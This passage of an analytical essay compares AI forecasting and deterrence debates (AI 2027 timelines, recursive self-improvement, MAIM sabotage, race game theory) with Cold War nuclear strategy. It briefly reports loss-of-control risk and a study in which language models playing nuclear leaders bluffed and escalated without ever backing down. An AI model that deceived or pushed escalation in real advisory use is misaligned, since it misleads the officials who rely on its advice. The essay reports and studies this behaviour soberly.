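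The shape of the curve also made other disagreements matter less than they should have. One forecaster thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought it would need 10 years, which is 80 times as long. The longer requirement delays the forecast by about 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve.

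The team gave arguments for acceleration that titotal found weak. One was that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. But that would mean progress inside the companies had been slower than it looked from the release dates, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. This could be true, but it does not explain why each doubling should take exactly 10 per cent less time than the one before, a figure the original model treated as certain.

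The forecasters replied that they had aimed for the least bad model they could produce, and that publishing it let others see how they had reached their dates and improve the model. This is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify the curve. Lifland released an updated model in June 2025 that included uncertainty about the rate of acceleration, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

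Outsiders could check this model far more easily than they could check the SIOP, because anyone could download the code. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier experiment in which someone set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

### What the first results can tell us

The two versions of the AI 2027 curve give similar predictions for the first year. The table shows the 80 per cent time horizon in each, excluding the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

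| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Over the first 12 months, the average doubling time is 4.5 months in one version and 4.1 in the other. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the actual doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, put it at 4 to 4.5 months. The starting rate in AI 2027 therefore fits these estimates well, but they cannot show whether the doublings are getting quicker.

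They also count against some of titotal's caution. In METR's data, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 3.5 months in 2024–25, and titotal warned that the recent speed might be temporary. At seven months per doubling, a 15-minute time horizon would have reached only 49 minutes after a year. Other cautious forecasts have also proved too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who expected a seven-month doubling time was wrong about 2025, but that error does not make the fastest forecasts right, including those of infinite time horizons by the end of 2028.

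Nuclear strategists never had results like these to test their main predictions. Their counts of Soviet missiles are a closer comparison to AI forecasts, because analysts could correct them using satellite photographs. AI forecasters get comparable evidence every few months.

But the measurements are becoming less useful just as the two curves separate. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure 50 per cent horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, above 16 hours. One model had already reached at least 16 hours. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, so by the time it reaches the 10 to 38 hours in the table, the 50 per cent horizon will be well beyond what METR's current tasks can measure. METR can write longer tasks, but it will need to find people to complete them for comparison. titotal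 notes that even within the measurable range, the human testers were neither top experts nor familiar with the tasks. The models' time horizons would be shorter if measured against experts doing familiar work.

### Can AI research accelerate itself?

AI 2027 also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to letting agents write whole files. It warns that the risk of losing control of AI systems might increase if they can build their own successors.

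Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research improves the algorithms again. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × 6.5 > 1.

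Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and e is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The 6.5 converts efficiency gains into points on that index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1 and e must be at least 0.15, or 15 per cent per point. They estimate from engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared that e has been about 9 per cent.

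If better algorithms raise efficiency by 10 per cent, the index goes up by about 0.6 points. This raises research productivity by a little under 6 per cent, which eventually raises efficiency by the same amount. Each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, so the acceleration dies out. If each index point raised research productivity by more than 15 per cent, each round would be larger than the last.

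The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, and the table shows what each would imply with their other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

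With the tenfold estimate, the current 9 per cent would be enough. As in the Safeguard debate, people who agree on the formula can reach opposite conclusions because they choose different inputs.

The estimate of 9 per cent is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues say it can also be calculated by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. This method gives 9 per cent only if companies spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on running models. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share, and elsewhere they assume it is still low. Either the 9 per cent is too high, or the older studies no longer apply to current models. Direct reports of productivity are no easier to use. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported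 a gain of about four times for one of its models.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's use to zero, the total would only halve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, since many observers think such agents find only the low-hanging fruit. Research could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work, in which case the economy might change little.

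*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two members of METR's team, describes its calibration as "very loose" and says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They think the feedback has been getting stronger, so a result below the threshold now is little reassurance about next year. The model is more useful for showing what to measure than for forecasting. AI companies could publish how much they spend on running models for research, or randomly vary the computing power they give to their teams. Cold War analysts had no comparable experiment to suggest for finding out how the Soviet leadership would respond to a limited nuclear strike.

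### Should existential risk estimates guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Like Rapoport on nuclear war, they point out that there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Better data on AI research would not solve this problem. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with intuition, and their intuitions differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less. The forecasting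 experts' median was 0.38 per cent.

A good record on other questions cannot show whose intuition to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. The second will greatly exaggerate the danger of one-in-a-million events. But with a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, because few events are rare enough for their estimates to differ.

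Their argument is strong against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, but weaker against using probabilities at all. Carlsmith observed that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if we make no forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has estimated it.

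Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not one. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. The reader is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification still stands.

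Another reader raised a problem that better estimates would not solve. An official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and cannot learn this from a single probability of doom. Two experts may both put the risk at 5 per cent while one thinks a new rule would cut it to 1 per cent and the other thinks it would do nothing. It is also unclear which efforts to prevent a disaster the experts assumed in giving that figure, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

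Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of milestones more useful because a forecaster can build up a record. But a good record on milestones does not show that someone can forecast existential risk. Someone who correctly predicted time horizons for 2026 has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise but hardly at all on his fifth. Similarly, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths caused by current AI would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but people are worried about future systems that may be very different.

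Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts report how much they don't know. If a die has a star on one side, blanks on two others, and three hidden sides, then between one and four of its six sides have stars. Generalising from the visible sides gives a one in three chance of rolling a star, but that single number doesn't show how much is unknown. Similarly, an expert who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance might have strong evidence for that figure or be guessing from hardly any. Lohn would ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

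This would have helped McNamara's officials, who received single-number estimates of deaths in a nuclear war. It would not improve the evidence, and experts could disagree about its strength as they do about the probability. But an official who learned that nearly all of a 25 per cent estimate came from ignorance would have good reason to fund research before choosing an expensive policy, if there was time.

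### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations are deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear, and that talk of an arms race with China helps them justify low standards for military AI. They contrast this with the Cold War-era work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the analysis of risks from nuclear power. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. He proposed limiting a person's risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 per year, about the level people accept in everyday life.

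Khlaaf and Myers West are right that estimating a risk and accepting it are separate decisions. But their account of the Cold War fits nuclear power much better than the SIOP, which the military drew up in secret.

Safety standards for ordinary equipment also rely on evidence that does not exist for an AI takeover. At the strictest level Khlaaf and Myers West list, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They could run that many trials on a valve, and perhaps on an AI system with a narrow military task, the use that most concerns Khlaaf and Myers West.

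A legislature could adopt Starr's limit after a full public debate and still not know whether AI met it, because estimates of existential risk from AI fall on both sides of the limit. If the catastrophe Carlsmith described killed everyone, his original estimate of 5 per cent by 2070 would average about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. The forecasting experts' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 would average about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit.

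## Does nuclear deterrence theory carry over to competition over advanced AI?

A government that thinks AI is too dangerous can restrain its own companies, but it can't give orders to a rival government. The Cold War superpowers had a similar problem and tried to restrain each other by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threatening sabotage to stop the United States or China from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

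### Deterrence by sabotage

If the United States were close to building superintelligence, Chinese leaders would fear that the Americans might lose control of it, which could endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate China. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so China would try to disable the project first. It could start by covertly sabotaging the AI's training and go as far as physically attacking data centres. American leaders who expected this would see little point in trying to build superintelligence, and Chinese leaders would be deterred for the same reason.

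Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, predict that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to endanger their survival. They propose measures to make those threats a stable deterrent. The proposal could fail even if the prediction is right, since rival states might sabotage each other's projects without either giving up.

The penalty for racing is also much smaller than the penalty for a nuclear attack. Suppose an AI project costs 1 unit and success would be worth 50. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 98 per cent. If the rival would also do 500 units of damage to the racing country, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough to deter it. A nuclear power can therefore deter an attack even if its retaliation is far from certain, but saboteurs would have to stop nearly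 every attempt at superintelligence if the prize is as large as Hendrycks and colleagues believe.

### Recognising a bid for superintelligence

A nuclear explosion on a country's territory is unmistakable and crosses a line that both sides know in advance. The victim can usually tell who attacked and, if enough of its weapons survive, can retaliate.

A bid for superintelligence would be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons program. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing for AI Frontiers,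 reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on them. This is a good reason to expect spying, but the intelligence it produces might still be inaccurate.

Even a well-informed rival would have to decide when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, says in *Refining MAIM* that such schemes assume there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that no such threshold is obvious. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity.

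False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is on the verge of superintelligence in 5 per cent of analysts' reviews. If the analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those cases and in 10 per cent of the others, about two in three alarms will be false. A Cold War leader with missiles on hidden submarines could wait after a doubtful warning, but under MAIM a leader who waits may lose the chance to stop the project.

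Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on transparency, which competitors may have little reason to provide.

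### Credible threats and anonymous attacks

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to hit them would not be credible. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, since a saboteur might need to disrupt only the most advanced project. But the victim might not know who was responsible, or might mistake the sabotage for a software fault. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the collection edited at RAND that many cyberattacks, assassinations and acts of sabotage could stay covert. The victim would then struggle to deter them by threatening punishment.

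Secrecy also weakens the deterrent effect of the sabotage itself. Engineers who blame a failed training run on a technical fault will fix the fault and try again. To deter them, the saboteur has to reveal something about what it did, which helps the victim defend itself and may provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues can propose methods that a rival would plausibly use or methods that send a clear message, but it is hard to find a method that meets both conditions.

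The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. For deterrence, it matters more whether the country under attack accepts that the attack is self-defence. Americans who believed they were building a commercial product would probably regard an attack on their data centres as the start of a war, whatever justification China gave.

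Mazarr draws most directly on Cold War history when he objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear stability depended on secure second-strike forces, whereas MAIM gives each side a standing reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that nuclear stability also required cities to stay vulnerable, as AI projects must under MAIM. The comparison is imperfect, because preventing nuclear war never required attacking a city, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack whenever its rival is not deterred.

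### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the RAND collection that American superintelligence probably would not leave China defenceless. The prospect of being left defenceless is China's supposed reason to sabotage an American project. He thinks AI is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. Bunn and Tsipis had made a similar point about testing an attack on missile silos. Fearon worries more about AI giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

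*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly concludes that even if miniature drones blocked missile launchers in an attack, dozens of warheads would probably remain ready to fire. But IAPS still assigned a probability of about 70 per cent to the premise that this argument counts against, partly because it expected Chinese awareness of AI's implications to grow.

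If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion and has less reason to start a war over data centres. His argument doesn't cover economic decline, or an AI that its makers can't control. Leaders may also not believe his argument. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, so they might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

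### Riding out the transition

Other RAND researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

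The two sides differ because they compare an AI project to different things. Frelinger and Mueller treat it somewhat like a retaliatory force, which is safer for everyone if an attacker cannot destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an advanced project to preparation for a first strike, so they consider one that nobody can stop dangerous. MAIM therefore depends on data centres staying vulnerable, which would undermine Rideout. A rival may also be unable to tell whether a hardened data centre is meant to survive an attack or to finish a bid for dominance.

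Mazarr's alternative combines resilience, formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI development, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than others, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. Another of his objections to MAIM is that a country could race to superintelligence before its rival attacked and then block the attack. That would require a sudden gain in power, which he considers unlikely. He can fairly say that MAIM fails on its own assumptions, but this objection is inconsistent with his own prediction of gradual progress.

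Gradual progress could still produce a large gap. Under the AI 2027 model's constant 4.5-month doubling time, the leader's time horizon is always about 3.4 times that of a rival eight months behind. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the leader's time horizon is about 8 times the rival's after two years and 66 times after three. Time horizons don't measure military power, but the example shows how much Mazarr's strategy depends on a fairly steady pace of progress. Resilience is still useful if he is wrong, because it doesn't require anyone to start a war on doubtful intelligence. It does little to reduce the danger that a country loses control of its own system.

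### How one payoff decides a race model

Many arguments about AI competition treat it as a game between two countries. In this table, each country can restrain its AI development or race, and the numbers are the payoffs to the country that chooses the row.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays more whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1 each instead of 3.

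Now suppose that the country that races alone may lose control of its system, so its expected payoff is only 2. If the rival restrains, restraint is now better, with a payoff of 3. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one because restraining alone still has a payoff of 0. Each country should restrain only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

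Even a modest risk of losing control of the AI can lower the expected payoff from winning from 5 to 2. If winning is worth 5 when the winner keeps control and −10 when it does not, a 20 per cent risk gives an expected payoff of 2. At 10 per cent it is 3.5, and at 15 per cent it is 2.75. With the other payoffs fixed, an adviser who puts the risk at 10 per cent will say that restraint is hopeless, while one who puts it at 15 per cent will say that it can work. AI forecasters' estimates of this risk differ by far more than five percentage points.

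Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more general version. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the cautious one has a probability x of winning, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c from the added danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, which is worth

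g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, then g is 20, and mutual caution is also an equilibrium if the harm from the shared danger is greater than 20.

Trust still matters when the danger is large. If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer the cost anyway, so a country that stays cautious only gives up its chance of winning. Given these payoffs, a country should be cautious only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is above g/c. This threshold is two-thirds when the cost is 30 and one-fifth when it is 100. Inspections could help by making each side more confident that the other is being cautious, and evidence that the danger is greater than leaders had thought could help by lowering the threshold.

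Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue until AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is only 10 and, before AGI arrives, a cautious country earns 2 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If countries must keep the same strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 17 per cent. Cooperation can therefore break down if forecasts suggest AGI is near, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

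*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game makes the two countries more competitive. Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repetition can support cooperation if countries punish those who break an agreement. Root also finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

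An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined how much safety competing teams would sacrifice. According to Abraham and colleagues, this depended on the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they knew. The model did not explain why the teams entered the race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman later studied when cooperation would be both desirable and stable. Their question raises a difficulty with racing for a decisive advantage: a larger prize gives a rival more reason to race, but also more reason to attack.

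Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". Its algebra is neutral, but the model assumes that AGI is a sudden break from earlier AI, that exactly one country develops it first and that both countries agree on its benefits and dangers. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr argues, A − B may be small and restraint fairly easy. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* instead describes a winner-takes-all race in which leaders fear losing sovereignty more than mutual destruction. In that race, A − B is enormous and deterrence doesn't create stability. Analysts can't tell which case applies by solving the game, because the cases assume different things about what the technology will do.

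### Is China racing to AGI?

A race model also requires two competitors. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in contention and that the free world's survival is at stake. An American government that accepts these claims has a strong reason to race.

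Mazarr finds little sign that Chinese officials see the competition this way. According to him, most reports on their views describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the most capable model. Chinese experts also expect open-source models to bring long-term influence over the AI that other countries use. For now, they do not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Mazarr relies on other people's reports, which might not cover a secret programme. Chinese views could also change quickly if an American company made a conspicuous advance.

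Hendrycks and Khoja think Americans should assume that Chinese analysts are "just as alert to the strategic importance of AI" as their American counterparts. This assumption is cautious, but it comes close to mirror imaging. Equally alert analysts can see the same progress and disagree about whether it will lead to superintelligence or mainly to better factories.

If Mazarr is right, China's leaders do not yet feel the fear that MAIM relies on. If they do not expect an American project to threaten their survival, they have no reason to risk attacking it. A mistaken belief that China is racing could also help to start a race. In the example where g is 20 and the cost is 30, an American president who thinks China is 50 per cent likely to be cautious will accelerate, even if China would have been cautious. China then has reason to accelerate too, and its response will look like proof that the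 president was right.

Satellite photographs eventually corrected the American belief in a missile gap. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images do not show whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or running factory software. Analysts would learn more from how China divides its spending and its best chips between a few very large training runs and ordinary applications.

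### What the wider nuclear analogy is good for

MAIM is one of many attempts to learn from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy to give advice on AI, found by searching academic databases and the web. These works cover the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

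AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. It has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and people can copy software but not uranium. Advanced chips would also be harder to control than uranium, because they give off no radiation and are harder to detect. After a company releases a trained model, controlling the chips that trained it may achieve little. Most researchers in the review agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though there could be one in military AI.

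Hatz argues that the analogy can still help by giving researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, warning them about policies that failed and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that locks in an American lead may likewise look unfair to Chinese leaders, even if Americans intend it to improve safety.

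The review is less useful for judging how often the analogy misleads people. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights into AI, and left out those that did not engage with a nuclear case or make recommendations. Researchers who studied the history and found nothing useful are therefore unlikely to appear. Hatz does report many criticisms, especially of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Borrowing nuclear terms can also bring in assumptions. Someone who calls sabotage "deterrence" may come to expect the stability of the nuclear balance without checking whether anything would produce it.

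### Simulated crises between language models

Some researchers use simulations to test these ideas because nobody can stage a real crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

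On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then chose their own moves at the same time. Each announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions, which Payne adapted from Kahn's "ladder" of escalation, ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

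The models often bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

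Payne also reports that the models behaved differently under time pressure. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. These figures rest on very few games. The published results imply that Claude played six open-ended games against the other models and GPT-5.2 played four. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against them overall, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 35 to 90 per cent. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

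The results are weak evidence about human leaders even where the sample is large enough. The models were almost certainly trained on texts that discuss Schelling and Kahn, so when they act as those strategists described, their behavior may reproduce the theory rather than confirm it. They also had no citizens to lose, unlike Brezhnev, who trembled at the button during an exercise, and Khrushchev, who withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. No model made a choice like Khrushchev's in 21 games. In an earlier experiment that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US–China crisis, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

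Payne acknowledges that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. His results bear more directly on the use of AI as an adviser, which defence ministries are already exploring. A president who asks an AI for options in a crisis would want to know whether it ever recommends backing down. Officials would have to test the specific model and prompt they planned to use, because changing either could change the advice.

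## Are AI strategists as closed a community as the nuclear strategists were?

A strategist who wrongly believes that China is racing to superintelligence may not discover the mistake if all his colleagues share it. RAND's analysts were wrong about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and one of them later described what it was like to work there at the time.

### RAND in 1958

Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when secret predictions of Soviet missile superiority were at their height. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls spending seventy hours a week on classified studies. His colleagues came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. He and Enthoven, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect it. The pay was excellent, but he told his former Harvard adviser that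 he would have worked there for nothing.

The analysts argued bluntly. Ellsberg was the youngest person at his first meeting and was supposed to be taking notes. When he offered an opinion, Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted, because nobody at Harvard or Cambridge had argued with him so directly since his student days.

But everyone in these arguments held a clearance and read the same intelligence. Almost no women at RAND had clearances, so after dinner parties the wives went to another room while the men discussed secrets. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president.

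The nuclear strategists could argue fiercely about how to protect American bombers from hundreds of Soviet missiles without asking whether the missiles existed. Ellsberg recalled the 1961 estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The official estimate that September was somewhat higher, but either number was far too small for a disarming attack. He later called his clearances his "undoing", because he had trusted the estimates they let him see. There was dissent inside the classified world, though, since the Army and Navy made lower forecasts.

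### Belfield's comparison

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) quotes many of these passages and asks people who work on AI risk whether they sound familiar. He had heard members of that community say the same things about pensions and working for free. His other example is the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. Germany decided in June 1942 against a crash programme. Belfield worries that AI safety researchers will one day support a crash programme to build AGI because they fear a rival, most likely China, that may not be racing.

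Belfield's first lesson is to make sure the race is real. He suggests watching whether a rival's best researchers stop publishing and where it uses its computing power. One reader objected that this was hindsight, because the scientists could not have known that Germany would give up. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

The lesson holds despite this objection. Suppose a country would lose 100 units by falling behind a rival that is racing. A crash programme would reduce that loss to 40, but would cause a loss of 30 if the rival were not racing. If the chance that the rival is racing is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 34 with the programme and 40 with waiting, so the government should start. If it could first find out what the rival was doing, its expected loss would fall to 16. A government can therefore be right to start a crash programme and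 still have a strong reason to keep checking whether it needs one.

Another reader objected that Belfield had selected cases where people overestimated their rivals. Americans had also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake is more common. His essay gives strategists a reason to check whether they are in a race, but it doesn't justify assuming that they aren't.

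The second lesson is to be careful when people demand secrecy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. Officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons. But a reader pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information and none resigned. By then they had put years into the project, which may have mattered more than secrecy. The United States also kept building ICBMs after it learned there was no missile gap.

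Belfield's third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. A reader found this puzzling, because the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield explained that experts should not join a race merely because it seems inevitable, and that they can leave if the reason for it disappears. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and by Belfield's account they kept working on the bomb. A drawback of resigning is that the people who stay may agree with one another even more.

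### How insular is AI safety?

AI safety researchers, who try to prevent harm from advanced AI, often depend on the same funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

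The same people also move between the funders, the companies and the organisations that check the companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR and helped investigate OpenAI in the summer of 2026. This does not prove that anyone's judgement is biased, but the group is about as small as the one Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked in 1959.

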